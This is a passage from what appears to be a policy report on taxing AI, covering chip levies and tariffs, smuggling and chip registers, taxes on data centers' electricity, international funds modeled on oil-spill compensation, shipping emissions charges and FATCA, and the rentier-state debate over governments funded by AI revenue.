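| 1% | $4.3 billion | $3.9 billion | $0.1 billion |
| 5% | $21.5 billion | $19.4 billion | $0.4 billion |
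| 25% | $108 billion | $97 billion | $2.2 billion |

The last column is close to what the United States does now. Its tariff exempts chips for American data centers, so $143.2 billion of processing units entered the country almost untaxed in the first half of 2026 (Hsiao 2026, *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*). A 25 percent tariff on those imports would have raised about $36 billion if purchases had stayed the same. In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said a broad chip tariff was coming but would exempt companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*). Such an exemption makes sense for a government that wants factories, but it would remove much of the revenue.

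The formula assumes that people buy as many chips as they did before the levy. If buyers bear the whole levy and each 1 percent rise in price cuts purchases by e percent, the formula's yield is multiplied by (1 − e × rate). The next table leaves 10 percent of sales untaxed.

| Rate | No response | e = 1 | e = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $19 billion | $18 billion | $17 billion |
| 25% | $97 billion | $73 billion | $48 billion |
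| 50% | $194 billion | $97 billion | Nothing |

Nobody has good evidence about e for AI chips. It may be low in a shortage, when somebody else will take any chip that one buyer gives up. Nvidia might also absorb part of the levy, since it could pay 25 percent of its revenue and still earn a large profit. But if it has been charging less than buyers would pay, it could raise its prices instead.

These totals also assume that one government can collect the levy on every sale. The United States comes closest because Nvidia is an American company, but Congress could not tax chips exported from American ports.

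### Paying before anyone has profited

A buyer pays a chip levy before it knows whether its investment will succeed. Suppose two developers each buy $10 billion of chips and pay a 10 percent levy. One goes bankrupt, and the other earns $100 billion. Each has paid $1 billion, which leaves less for the first developer's creditors and takes only 1 percent of the second's earnings.

The levy is therefore a poor way to share a windfall, but it brings in money early. The government has its $1 billion even if the successful developer later moves its profits to a tax haven. It could also subtract the levy from any tax the developer later owes on profit, much as it credits workers for tax withheld from their wages. That would help the developer that succeeds, but the one that fails would get nothing unless the government paid refunds.

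A new levy also misses chips that companies already own. If Congress announced one a year in advance, the largest companies would buy as many chips as they could before it began, while younger rivals would pay the levy on nearly all the chips they used.

### When the levy helps a rival

A high levy can also send customers to another supplier. Suppose a Chinese company can buy one Nvidia chip for $30,000 or get the same work from two chips made by China's Huawei for $18,000 each. The Huawei chips cost $6,000 more in total, so the buyer chooses Nvidia as long as the levy is below 20 percent. At 25 percent, the Nvidia chip costs $37,500 and the buyer switches. The United States then collects nothing, and Huawei receives $36,000 that it can use to improve its next chip.

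If Huawei then cuts its price to $16,500, any levy above 10 percent drives customers away. A rate that works at first can therefore become too high as the rival's offer improves.

Huawei is also constrained, because its manufacturer cannot buy ASML's best machines, which makes advanced chips expensive and hard to produce in large numbers. American export controls and Beijing's import restrictions have probably done much more than the 25 percent tariff to make Chinese companies buy Chinese chips, since both had kept most Nvidia chips out before anyone paid it. Huang estimates that the Chinese market Nvidia has left is worth about $100 billion a year.

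A levy on all buyers would be less risky than one on Chinese buyers alone, because most companies outside China have less reason to choose Huawei. But they could switch to Google's or Amazon's chips if the levy covered only Nvidia's.

### Smuggling and missing records

Chips that reach China without a license escape the American tariff. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. At $30,000 each, 140,000 chips would be worth $4.2 billion, or about 3 percent of Nvidia's revenue at the time.

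Even the figures for a single customer's purchases differ. US prosecutors are investigating Megaspeed, a computing company in Singapore, over suspected diversion of chips to China. A letter from Democratic leaders of the Senate Finance Committee (2026) and the Banking Committee puts Megaspeed's purchases from Nvidia at nearly $12 billion between March 2024 and June 2025. An earlier letter on the website of the Senate Banking Committee (2026) puts them at more than $4.8 billion since June 2024. Neither figure shows how many chips, if any, reached China.

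Smuggling would matter much less to a levy on all chips than to one that depends on their destination, which gives buyers a reason to hide where the chips are going. Megaspeed bought its chips from Nvidia, so if Nvidia had owed a levy on every sale, it would have owed one on these chips wherever they ended up.

Nvidia's accounts also show how hard it is to tell from sales records where chips go. For its financial year to January 2025, Nvidia reported revenue by billing address, and Singapore accounted for more than $23 billion, or 18 percent. Nvidia noted that the products were "almost always shipped elsewhere." The next year it switched to reporting by the location of customers' headquarters and no longer listed Singapore. A tax office cannot tell from either method where the chips are running. The December letter asks whether Nvidia's tax returns described the Singapore sales correctly.

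A chip register, like the one Irwin and colleagues suggest, could fill this gap. Much like a vehicle register, it would list each chip's serial number, owner and location, with a new entry whenever the chip changed owners. A tax office could compare the entries with the manufacturer's shipments and the owner's declared equipment.

A register would also make an annual charge possible. A company buying a $30,000 chip could pay $600 a year for five years instead of $3,000 at purchase. If the company failed after two years, it would have paid $1,200, and the chip's next owner would pay the rest. The annual charge would cover chips that companies owned before the levy began, too.

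Owners could still lie about where their chips are. The Chip Security Act, a 2025 bill, would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location. One method is to send the chip a coded message and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers a computer in Frankfurt within 5 milliseconds can be at most 500 kilometers away. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is farther away, because a busy network could have delayed it. The method also has to stop a nearby computer from answering in the chip's place.

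Most supporters of registers and location checks want them to enforce export controls, not to collect taxes. The data would show that a chip exists and roughly where it is, but not how much income it generates. If several countries shared a register, each could also see how much computing power the others had, which some would refuse to reveal.

### Taxing a data center's electricity

Large data centers are hard to hide and harder to move. Power companies also meter the electricity these centers use, which gives the tax office a record that doesn't come from the taxpayer.

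Virginia's new tax on data centers' electricity uses this advantage. Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed a federal excise tax on data centers' energy use, according to Roll Call.

An electricity tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour would collect $8.8 million a year from a data center that draws a steady 100 megawatts, which adds up to 876 million kilowatt-hours a year. If American data centers use about 200 terawatt-hours a year, the same tax nationwide would raise about $2 billion. A 1 percent levy on Nvidia's data center sales would raise more than twice as much. The electricity tax collected per AI answer would fall as chips became more efficient.

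Local governments may want the money mainly to cover the costs that data centers impose on their neighbors. Faivre and Cen note that the Ohio utility AEP told residential customers to expect a $27 increase in their bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centers. Other customers may also have to pay for power lines built for data centers that then use less power than planned. Ohio's regulator now makes large data centers pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, so one that reserves 100 megawatts but uses 50 pays for 85.

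That is a utility charge, but a tax could also fall on reserved capacity. Faivre and Cen explain that such a tax would encourage companies to use power steadily, while a tax on actual use would encourage them to use less.

### Why states give the money back

Many states have exempted data center equipment from sales tax to attract investment. If the 100-megawatt data center contained $3 billion of chips and other equipment, a 6 percent sales tax would raise $180 million at purchase. The 1-cent electricity tax would raise only $44 million over five years, so a state that exempted the equipment and taxed the power would collect $136 million less over that period than one that did the reverse.

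Virginia used such an exemption for years while it became the world's largest data center market. The state legislature's audit commission put companies' savings at $928 million in the 2023 financial year. Ramzanali counts sales tax exemptions and property tax abatements among the ways the tax system helps fund the AI boom.

States compete for data centers because an owner can still change the location until construction starts. Suppose two equally attractive states want the same data center. It will pay $40 million a year in property tax, plus $30 million in sales tax on its equipment unless the state exempts it. If both states have the same policy, each has an even chance of getting the data center. The table shows the tax revenue one of them can expect.

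| | Other state taxes equipment | Other state exempts it |
|---|---|---|
| This state taxes equipment | $35 million | Nothing |
| This state exempts it | $40 million | $20 million |

Each state gains by offering the exemption, whatever the other does, so both offer it and each expects $20 million instead of $35 million. In reality, power supply, land and fast connections also affect where companies build, so a state that offers those can charge more. Ohio and Utah have begun to limit their incentives or add conditions to them.

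Companies could not avoid a federal tax like Warren's by building in another state, though they could still build abroad. Existing data centers are easier to tax than future ones, but a state that suddenly taxed them heavily would have trouble attracting new ones.

### Gains that arise somewhere else

A tax on electricity use doesn't depend on what AI earns. The data center in the example owes Virginia $8.8 million at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour whether its models bring in $100 million a year or $10 billion. Wyden's tax on data center revenue would track those earnings more closely, but it would also leave out what a developer earns above the cost of its computing.

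Virginia has a good claim to payment for the power, water and land that data centers use, but a weaker claim to the profit from AI services sold to people in other countries. Those countries cannot tax electricity used in Virginia. If a data center operator raises its prices to cover Virginia's tax, customers abroad may pay part of it.

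## International charges collected without a world tax office

Countries with AI users but no chip factories or data centers would need other governments to share the revenue they collect. Governments already cooperate on a few international charges. The table compares three of them and one American law that makes foreign banks help enforce a tax.

| Charge | Who owes | Who measures | Who sends the money | What happens on refusal |
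|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil pollution funds | Companies that receive a lot of oil by sea | Their governments | The companies, directly to the fund | Interest and lawsuits; delayed compensation for governments |
| Shipping emissions charge (not yet adopted) | Ships that burn dirty fuel | The ship, with outside checks | The ship, directly to a fund | Flag states and ports enforce payment |
| Air-ticket levy | Airlines, in France's version | The airline | The airline, to its local tax office | Ordinary national tax penalties |
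| FATCA, an American law | American taxpayers with accounts abroad | Foreign banks | The taxpayer | The bank loses 30 percent of certain US payments |

### Oil companies and tanker spills

In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall and spilled more than 100,000 tonnes of crude oil. Governments responded with treaties under which the shipowner's insurer pays for a spill up to a limit and an international fund pays much of the rest. Oil companies also set up their own compensation scheme by contract and ended it in 1997, once the treaties had largely replaced it.

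The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds, in London, have paid out £823 million since 1978, according to IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026). The main one, the 1992 Fund, has 123 member states. Each year their governments send it the name and address of every company that received more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea, and how much each received. The fund then invoices the companies directly. A government owes the money only if it has volunteered to pay (IOPC Funds, 2025).

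Oil counts toward the charge each time a ship delivers it to a port in a member state, even if it came from another port in the same country. Companies can't avoid the charge by landing oil in a nonmember country and moving it overland to a member.

The member states decide how much money the fund needs and divide that sum by the tonnes of oil received. The table shows the charges due in March 2026 and the bill for a company that received 10 million tonnes in each of the years used to calculate them.

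| Purpose | Total charge | Year of oil deliveries | Company's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administration and smaller claims | £8 million | 2024 | £55,355 |
| *Bow Jubail* spill, Netherlands, 2018 | £6.5 million | 2017 | £42,006 |
| *Princess Empress* spill, Philippines, 2023 | £5 million | 2022 | £34,586 |
| *Marine Honour* spill, Singapore, 2024 | £15 million | 2023 | £104,126 |
| Total | £34.5 million | | £236,073 |

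The company pays a charge of about 2.4 pence per tonne on oil that costs a few hundred pounds per tonne. It can't avoid the bill for a large spill by importing less afterwards, because the fund bases the charge on deliveries from the year before the spill. The fund returns any money left over. After the *Erika* spill off France in 1999, it collected £118 million and gave back £51.2 million. Since 1996, the 1992 Fund has charged about £780 million in total and returned about £104 million.

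In September 2023, only 0.25 percent of all the money the fund had ever charged was overdue, according to Comité Maritime International's *The IOPCFunds*. The treaty lets the fund sue in the courts of every member state and requires governments to set penalties for nonpayment in their own law. The fund avoids the obstacle that stopped India from recovering its tax in England, because a company's own country has made the debt enforceable.

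### When governments do not report

The fund has more trouble with governments than with companies. At the end of 2025, 30 members had not sent in all their oil reports. The Dominican Republic's were missing for 26 years, Syria's for 16 and Albania's for 12. If a government doesn't report its oil companies, the fund doesn't know whom to invoice, and companies elsewhere pay more.

Since 2016, a government that is two years behind with its reports, or whose companies are two years behind with their payments, has had to wait for its own compensation after a spill. It also loses the right to seats on some of the fund's governing bodies (IOPC Funds, 2025). The rule applied to 16 states at the end of 2025. The penalty is weak, because a government that never has a spill loses almost nothing. After a spill, the fund still assesses the government's claim and pays it once the missing reports arrive,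 and the delay doesn't apply to fishermen or hotel owners.

In 2023 members therefore allowed the fund's director to estimate the missing oil and send invoices based on the estimates. The remaining loss is probably small as a result. The fund based its 2026 administrative charge on 1.445 billion tonnes of reported and estimated oil, about 20 million more than members had reported by the end of 2025. At the 2026 rate, the charge on 20 million tonnes is about £110,000. But nobody knows how accurate the estimates are, and members still regularly complain about states that do not report.

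Sanctions can also prevent a willing member from paying. Lloyd's List's *Sanctions stopping Iran paying into oil spill fund* reports that Iran told other governments sanctions had prevented it from paying, and that the oil spill fund waived the interest. A common fund therefore depends on whoever controls the banking system, even if all its members want to pay.

### Why oil importers' governments accept the charge

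The fund works like insurance for coastal members, any of which could need help after a spill. Companies in the Philippines received only about 0.5 percent of the oil that members reported for 2024, but by the end of 2025 the fund had paid out 2.4 billion pesos (roughly $40 million) for the *Princess Empress* spill there, mostly to people in the fishing industry.

Members have also made concessions to large payers. When a supplementary fund for very expensive spills first collected money in 2006, Japan accounted for almost 32 percent of the oil. The treaty temporarily capped Japanese companies' share of contributions at 20 percent and divided the difference among companies in other countries. The fund has only 34 members, but they include most of the large importers.

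The United States attends the oil funds' meetings as an observer and has its own spill fund. China takes part only for Hong Kong. The oil funds can operate without them because most of the spills they cover and the oil imports they charge reach other countries' coasts and ports. An AI fund would find it far harder to operate without either country.

### A charge on ships' emissions

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has negotiated a much larger charge. In April 2025, its environment committee approved the draft Net-Zero Framework, which would make ships pay for some of their greenhouse gas emissions, but governments have not adopted it.

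The rules would cover large oceangoing ships (above 5,000 gross tonnage), which emit 85 percent of international shipping's carbon dioxide (IMO 2025). Each ship would report how much greenhouse gas its fuel emits per unit of energy, including emissions from producing the fuel. The average is 93.3 grams per megajoule. In the 2025 draft, the looser limit for 2028 was 4 percent below that average and the stricter one was 17 percent below.

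Suppose a ship burns about 10,000 tonnes of average fuel in a year, which provides 400 million megajoules.

| Part of the ship's emissions | Tonnes | Price per tonne | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the stricter limit | 30,976 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Between the two limits | 4,852 | $100 | $485,000 |
| Above the looser limit | 1,493 | $380 | $567,000 |

The ship would owe about $1.05 million. Pacific island states had originally asked for a flat charge on all emissions, which at $100 per tonne would have cost the same ship $3.7 million. Ships could also cover part of what they owed with credits from cleaner ships.

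The owner would pay a fund run by the IMO, not a national treasury. The IMO says the charge is not a global carbon tax, both for this reason and because owners of ships within the limits would pay nothing and those with the cleanest ships would earn rewards. But owners of ships that exceeded the limits would have to pay, so the charge still counts as a levy for this report.

The IMO has no police or coast guard, so its members would enforce the charge. The country whose flag a ship flies must make it comply, and ports may inspect foreign ships and hold them until they comply. Almost every cargo ship needs ports in several countries, and the underlying treaty bars ports from treating ships from nonmember countries more favorably than others. A shipowner would therefore gain little by registering a ship in a country that had stayed out.

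### How the vote failed

The framework needs a two-thirds majority of the treaty members voting, not counting abstentions. It then takes effect automatically after 16 months unless a third of the members, or members with half of the world's merchant tonnage, object within the first ten months.

The United States left the talks in April 2025 and threatened "reciprocal measures", according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond (2025). It repeated the threat in August. Just before governments met in October to adopt the framework, it listed measures it might take against countries that supported it. These included closing American ports to their ships, restricting visas for crews, charging extra port fees and imposing sanctions on officials, according to PortCalls' *Shipping emissions pact fails to get approval, talks to resume next year*. American ministers said the charge could raise shipping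 costs by 10 percent or more.

Saudi Arabia then proposed delaying the decision for a year. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions, according to Argus' *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025). Some countries that had backed the plan in April voted for the delay, while Greece, Cyprus and Japan abstained.

The threats probably mattered, because the motion to delay would have failed if five of its supporters had voted the other way. It is less clear that the charge would have passed without the threats. If the same 106 countries had voted on adoption, the framework would have needed 71 votes, 22 more than had opposed the delay. Some countries that wanted more time might have voted yes, but others objected to the cost.

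Control over who may enter a port would have enforced the charge, and the United States threatened to use the same power. It didn't need a large merchant fleet, because exporters everywhere want to reach American customers.

Governments met again in London from November 30 to December 4, 2026, but did not vote. They put off the choice between the charge and an alternative until 2027, according to ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026). IMO Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez argued that forcing a decision could make the rules harder to carry out later (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*).

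Delegates agreed on an outline for a new text. It would start with one limit instead of two and leave the new targets open. It also includes a proposal from a group of countries including Saudi Arabia and Iraq to let shipowners invest in emission-cutting projects instead of paying the fund. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) points out that owners might then profit from missing their targets. A delegate told the publication that small island states would be the last to benefit, because owners would choose profitable projects.

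Talks resume in the spring, and the committee will hold a one-day session on April 8, 2027. The adjourned session could resume on October 15, according to The Shipping Tribune's *IMO moves towards convergence on new rules to cut ship emissions*. Under the outline, the rules would take effect in 2029, and ships would have to comply from January 2030.

### A levy on air tickets

Countries can also fund a common purpose without agreeing on one tax. In 2006, France began charging airlines for each passenger who left a French airport, starting at €1 for an economy flight within Europe and €4 for a longer one. That year, France, Brazil, Chile, Norway and Britain founded Unitaid, which works to make treatments for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria cheaper and easier to get. About ten countries, including Chile, South Korea, Mali and Niger, have used an air-ticket levy to help fund Unitaid.

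Each country collects the air passenger levy under its own law. An airline flying 200 long-distance economy passengers out of Paris owed €800, or €4 per passenger, whether the airline was French or American. The airline already counted its passengers, and it had planes and ticket sales in France, so French officials could pursue it if it refused to pay.

Each government decides how much of the money it collects to pass on, which is the system's weak point. Britain has paid Unitaid from its ordinary budget without adopting the levy, and a country with the levy can spend the money on something else. In March 2025, France raised the tax on an economy ticket within Europe from €2.63 to €7.40, mainly to help its own budget.

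An AI levy could begin in the same way. Each country would tax AI subscriptions sold to its residents and give part of the revenue to a common fund. Countries could start without waiting for the United States or for one another, but the fund would have no right to the money.

### American clients of foreign banks

The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, but before 2010 its tax office often could not find out about their foreign accounts. Swiss banks, for example, kept clients' names secret. The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) of 2010 required banks around the world to report their American clients. If a bank refuses, anyone paying it certain income from the United States, such as interest and dividends, must withhold 30 percent of the payment.

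Congress could tax a Zurich bank's American income before the money left New York, even though it could not send inspectors into the bank. Suppose a foreign bank owns $10 billion of American shares and bonds that pay 4 percent, or $400 million, a year. If the bank refuses to report its American clients' accounts, it loses 30 percent of that income, or $120 million a year. If it earns $3 million a year from those clients, keeping their accounts secret makes no financial sense. The bank could sell its American investments instead, but few large banks can do without American markets.

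Banks also had to obey local privacy laws, many of which prohibited the reports. More than 100 governments therefore signed agreements with the United States. Under most of these agreements, a bank reports to its own tax office, which sends the data to Washington. FATCA worked, usually without collecting the 30 percent charge, because the United States controlled something banks needed and the banks' governments preferred changing the law to seeing them punished.

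Other countries paid much of the cost. Banks bought new computer systems and searched their records for Americans. In the example, a bank facing reporting costs of more than $3 million a year would be better off closing its American clients' accounts. Some banks did turn Americans away, which hurt people who had left the United States as babies and barely thought of themselves as American. The United States also promised to send other governments less information than it demanded from them.

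The benefit to the US Treasury is less clear. Congress's forecasters expected the law to raise $8.7 billion over ten years. In 2022, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found that the IRS had spent $574 million on the law and could show only $14 million in revenue from enforcing it. That figure leaves out tax from people who declared their accounts because they expected their bank to report the accounts anyway. Still, a government can force companies to hand over data and then fail to use it well.

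FATCA eventually helped other countries too. In 2014, the OECD published a similar reporting standard, and more than 100 jurisdictions now exchange account data under it. The United States, which had already obtained the information it wanted through its own law, has not joined.

### A common fund for AI

States that host chips or cloud companies could combine the oil fund's invoices with FATCA's enforcement method. They would let developers use computing power on their territory only if the developers paid into a common fund.

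Governments would first agree on the fund's budget and on a unit to measure, such as an hour's use of a standard AI chip. Cloud companies and data center owners would report each large developer's hours to their government, which would pass the totals to the fund. The fund would then invoice the developers.

Suppose the fund's budget is $10 billion and large developers use 50 billion chip-hours a year. The rate is then 20 cents per chip-hour, so a developer that keeps a million chips running all year owes about $1.75 billion. If it refuses to pay, the fund goes to court in a member state. Once the fund wins, cloud companies in all member states must stop serving the developer, and chip companies must stop selling to it.

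A developer could move to a data center in a non-member state. If it spends $20 billion a year on computing, moving saves money as long as computing there costs less than 8.75 percent more. A host state would have good reason to offer such a deal, since it would gain jobs and tax revenue. Members could respond by refusing to sell chips to hosts that stay out. They could also copy the oil fund's rule on overland deliveries and charge for computing done outside member states for customers inside them, though they might have to rely on the developer for the figures.

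The precedents suggest four conditions for such a fund to work.

A charge is easier to collect when few companies pay it, because fewer invoices mean fewer disputes. AI looks suitable because a small number of companies do most frontier model training. The number of payers matters less when the penalty is severe, as FATCA showed by reaching banks all over the world.

Chip-hours are harder to measure than tonnes of oil, because chips differ in speed and companies such as Google own both the models and the machines, but they are easier to measure than worldwide profit. A charge on chip-hours, like a chip levy, would ignore profit, so it is better suited to a modest fund than to sharing a windfall.

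Oil-importing countries have a reason to stay in the international oil spill funds because they get compensation if a tanker spills oil on their coast. An AI fund could similarly compensate victims of serious AI accidents, or of cyberattacks that use AI, in any member state. Developers might accept the charge if the fund also settled claims that would otherwise lead to lawsuits in dozens of countries. A fund that only made transfers to poorer countries might do more good, but its largest payers would have much less reason to stay.

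The hardest condition to meet is the **consent of the chokepoint states**. The United States could use its control over chip companies, cloud companies and developers to collect money for itself, as it does with the tariff on chips bound for China, or to protect those companies from other countries' charges. It won American groups an exemption from parts of the global minimum tax and helped delay the shipping charge, which most of the parties backed.

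Governments are also more likely to make trade threats over a large charge than a small one. The oil fund's bill for March 2026 was £34.5 million, spread over more than a billion tonnes, and few governments would risk a quarrel over 2.4 pence a tonne. An AI fund collecting $10 billion a year would be roughly 200 times as large, which is well worth a trade threat, and most of the money would come from companies from one country.

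A coalition without the United States could instead make payment a condition of access to its customers. If a developer earned $9 billion on $30 billion of sales in member countries, paying $1.75 billion would be cheaper than leaving. But the United States could respond with tariffs, as it has threatened to do over digital services taxes, and the coalition would have to hold together even though each member had a reason to seek its own exemption.

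The United States might join if the terms resembled Japan's. Members could cap American companies' share of the bill at, say, 40 percent for the first ten years, even if they used 70 percent of the computing. On a $10 billion budget, that would cut their payments from $7 billion to $4 billion. Companies in other countries would pay the difference, which would double their bill from $3 billion to $6 billion.

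## Who governments answer to when AI firms supply the revenue

A government that collects large sums from AI companies needs less money from everyone else, and some researchers fear that it would listen less to the public as a result. They reason that a state that depends on its citizens' taxes has to bargain with them, because citizens can evade taxes, protest or stop working. AI may move income, and the taxes on it, from millions of workers to a few companies. Governments would then have less reason to do what citizens want.

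The argument comes from research on oil states. In 1970 the economist Hossein Mahdavy, writing about Iran, described a "rentier state" as one that receives large rents from abroad. A rent is income from controlling something scarce, such as an oil field. The economist Hazem Beblawi added that only a few people in such a state produce the wealth, while the rest distribute or spend it.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of economies, cultures and states without any AI system seizing power, because institutions would stop needing people. In their view, a government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to keep its citizens represented. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) make a similar argument about public investment. Governments build schools partly because educated workers pay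 more tax, and that reason disappears if workers no longer bring in revenue.

### Does taxation make governments listen?

The history of European parliaments supports the idea that taxpayers can bargain, but evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) cites a study of Kuwait and Qatar, where rulers became less accountable to local merchants after the discovery of oil. Another study, of Jordan, linked a fall in foreign aid and money sent home by workers abroad to stronger demands for representation. But the political scientist John Waterbury found little sign that Middle Eastern taxpayers had ever demanded that rulers account for their spending. Harsh taxes there led to revolts but not to pressure for democracy.

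Citizens also have power that doesn't depend on paying taxes. Retired people usually pay less tax than workers, yet politicians court them because they vote. Drago and Laine accept that governments care about people who can remove them from office as well as people who bring in money, so their argument is weaker for a country with free elections than for a dictatorship.

### How far revenue could shift

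In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average OECD member's revenue, according to The Intelligence Curse. Oil supplies about 30 percent of Norway's revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. Most rich countries therefore depend on companies far less than an oil state depends on oil. Workers' share of US income has changed little in the past, but Kulveit and colleagues expect it to fall because AI could replace people in nearly all mental work.

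The table shows what would happen in an invented country that taxes wages at 30 percent and capital income at 15 percent. The amounts are per $100 of national income.

| Workers' share of income | Tax from wages | Tax from capital | Total | Wages' part of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $18 | $6 | $24 | 75% |
| 40% | $12 | $9 | $21 | 57% |
| 20% | $6 | $12 | $18 | 33% |
| 10% | $3 | $13.50 | $16.50 | 18% |

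If workers' share fell to 20 percent, the government could restore its revenue to $24 by raising the tax on capital to 22.5 percent. But wages would then supply only a quarter of that revenue, so the higher tax would make the government more dependent on the owners of capital.

Owners of capital include landlords, small businesses and pension funds, so a shift from wages to capital doesn't by itself give a few AI companies control of the budget. The companies would also have to keep most of the gains as profit, which they may not if competition and open-weight models push prices down. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment scenarios, points out that these scenarios also assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

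VAT would keep some revenue coming from citizens, but only while they had money of their own to spend. If a household lived on a government payment of $1,000 a month and spent it all on goods with Germany's 19 percent VAT, the government would get back about $160 of its own money. The tax would therefore give the household no bargaining power.

### The dispute over oil and democracy

Ross made the first careful statistical test of whether oil makes countries less democratic. He compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 on a democracy index from 0 to 10, allowing for income, religion, earlier type of government and OECD membership. A country as reliant on oil exports as Kuwait or Nigeria scored about 1.5 points lower because of its oil. Other minerals had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports did not. This fits the rentier theory, since farming employs many people and brings governments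 little rent.

The effect was larger in poor countries. Ross estimated that if a country of 20 million people began exporting $10 billion of oil a year, within five years it would lose 0.93 points if its average income was $800 and 0.16 points if it was $8,000.

Oil states may also differ from other countries in lasting ways that Ross did not measure. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing each country with itself at different times, a method called "fixed effects". When Ross tried this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant, as he acknowledged in a footnote.

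Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, used that method on data going back to 1800 and found no resource curse. They also examined 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. Only eight seemed to become less democratic as resource income rose, while 19 became more democratic and 26 showed no clear pattern.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data. They objected that oil states may have become more democratic and still have fallen behind countries without oil. From 1940 to 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without oil did so more than twice as often as those with it.

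Andersen and Ross think the change came from a shift in who received the oil money. Foreign companies took much of the profit until governments nationalized the industry in the 1970s. One study they cite found that expropriation raised governments' share of the profit from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. This is the best evidence for the rentier argument, because oil seems to have mattered only once it funded the state.

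The effect of oil income on democracy is modest and depends on how researchers measure it. In one of Andersen and Ross's models, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if the change began in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it began in 1984.

Later work has not settled the question. Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that scholars mistook particular events in the Middle East and North Africa for a worldwide pattern. Aytaç et al. (2016) find that oil harms democracy where people depend on powerful patrons, but not where they mostly deal with one another through contracts. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, think researchers may be further from agreement than they were a decade earlier.

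Ross now makes a narrower claim, writing in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013) that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. The evidence for this is much stronger than the evidence that oil turns democracies into dictatorships. This suggests that AI revenue would help existing autocrats more than it would threaten established democracies.

### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

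Norway is the usual example of a democracy that handled oil well. When it discovered oil in the 1960s, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with capable officials, working courts and a critical press. By 2025 its oil fund was worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden doubts that countries without such institutions could easily copy Norway's success.

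Norway shows that a democracy can collect large oil rents and still answer to voters. But most Norwegians still work, and about 70 percent of the government's revenue comes from sources other than oil. No democracy has yet had to manage without both its citizens' labor and most of their taxes, the case that worries Kulveit and colleagues. They also expect AI to replace soldiers, police and officials, whom even oil-rich dictators need. If AI did all of this, the evidence from oil could understate the danger.

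People who lose political influence can still keep their public services. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received slightly more than $8,000 of resource income per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocratic ruler throughout. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor.

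The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to the threat of revolt, which made some rulers spend on the public to stay in power. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and cheap drones could remove that threat. Their reply seems right, though it concerns weapons and policing more than revenue.

### Would an early token tax help?

Irwin and colleagues use the rentier argument to urge governments to pass token taxes soon, before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. But the paper overstates the lesson from oil by claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman.

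A token tax could make a government dependent on a few AI companies, because they would send it the money. At a low rate this would hardly matter, since the government would still get most of its revenue elsewhere. If the tax replaced most of the lost revenue from taxes on wages, the government would have a strong reason to protect those companies' sales.

The case for acting early is stronger if the law also specifies who gets the money. Voters could secure a right to part of the revenue while they still have bargaining power, and the tax could begin later, when AI profits are large. A later parliament could repeal that right, but ending a payment that millions of people already receive is harder than never introducing it.

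### When a company can threaten the budget

A company that supplies much of a government's revenue can influence the law by threatening to leave. Suppose one developer pays 20 percent of a country's taxes and says it will leave if parliament passes a safety law. If ministers think there is a 30 percent chance that it will follow through, the expected loss from passing the law is 6 percent of revenue. If ten developers each paid 2 percent and only one made the same threat, the expected loss would be 0.6 percent.

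Oil companies once had this kind of power. Andersen and Ross describe how, until the 1970s, a handful of Western companies controlled the shipping and marketing of almost all the world's petroleum. The companies also obtained very favorable contracts and kept most of the profit through the prices they charged their own subsidiaries. A host government could seize an oil well but would have trouble selling the oil.

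In 1951, Iran nationalized the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, now BP. The company organized a boycott, and other producers replaced the missing oil. Iran's exports nearly stopped, and the government lost one of its main sources of income. In 1953, Britain and the United States backed a coup against the prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh. The next year, a group of Western companies took over running Iran's oil industry.

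Oil-exporting governments gained bargaining power over oil companies in the 1960s and 1970s, when oil became scarcer and exporters acted together. They also had an advantage that most countries lack with AI, because an oil company cannot move an oil field. An AI developer can copy its model to another country in hours, although its data centers have to stay behind. The United States has more bargaining power than most countries because many of the developers' staff, owners and suppliers are there.

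### Who would control the money

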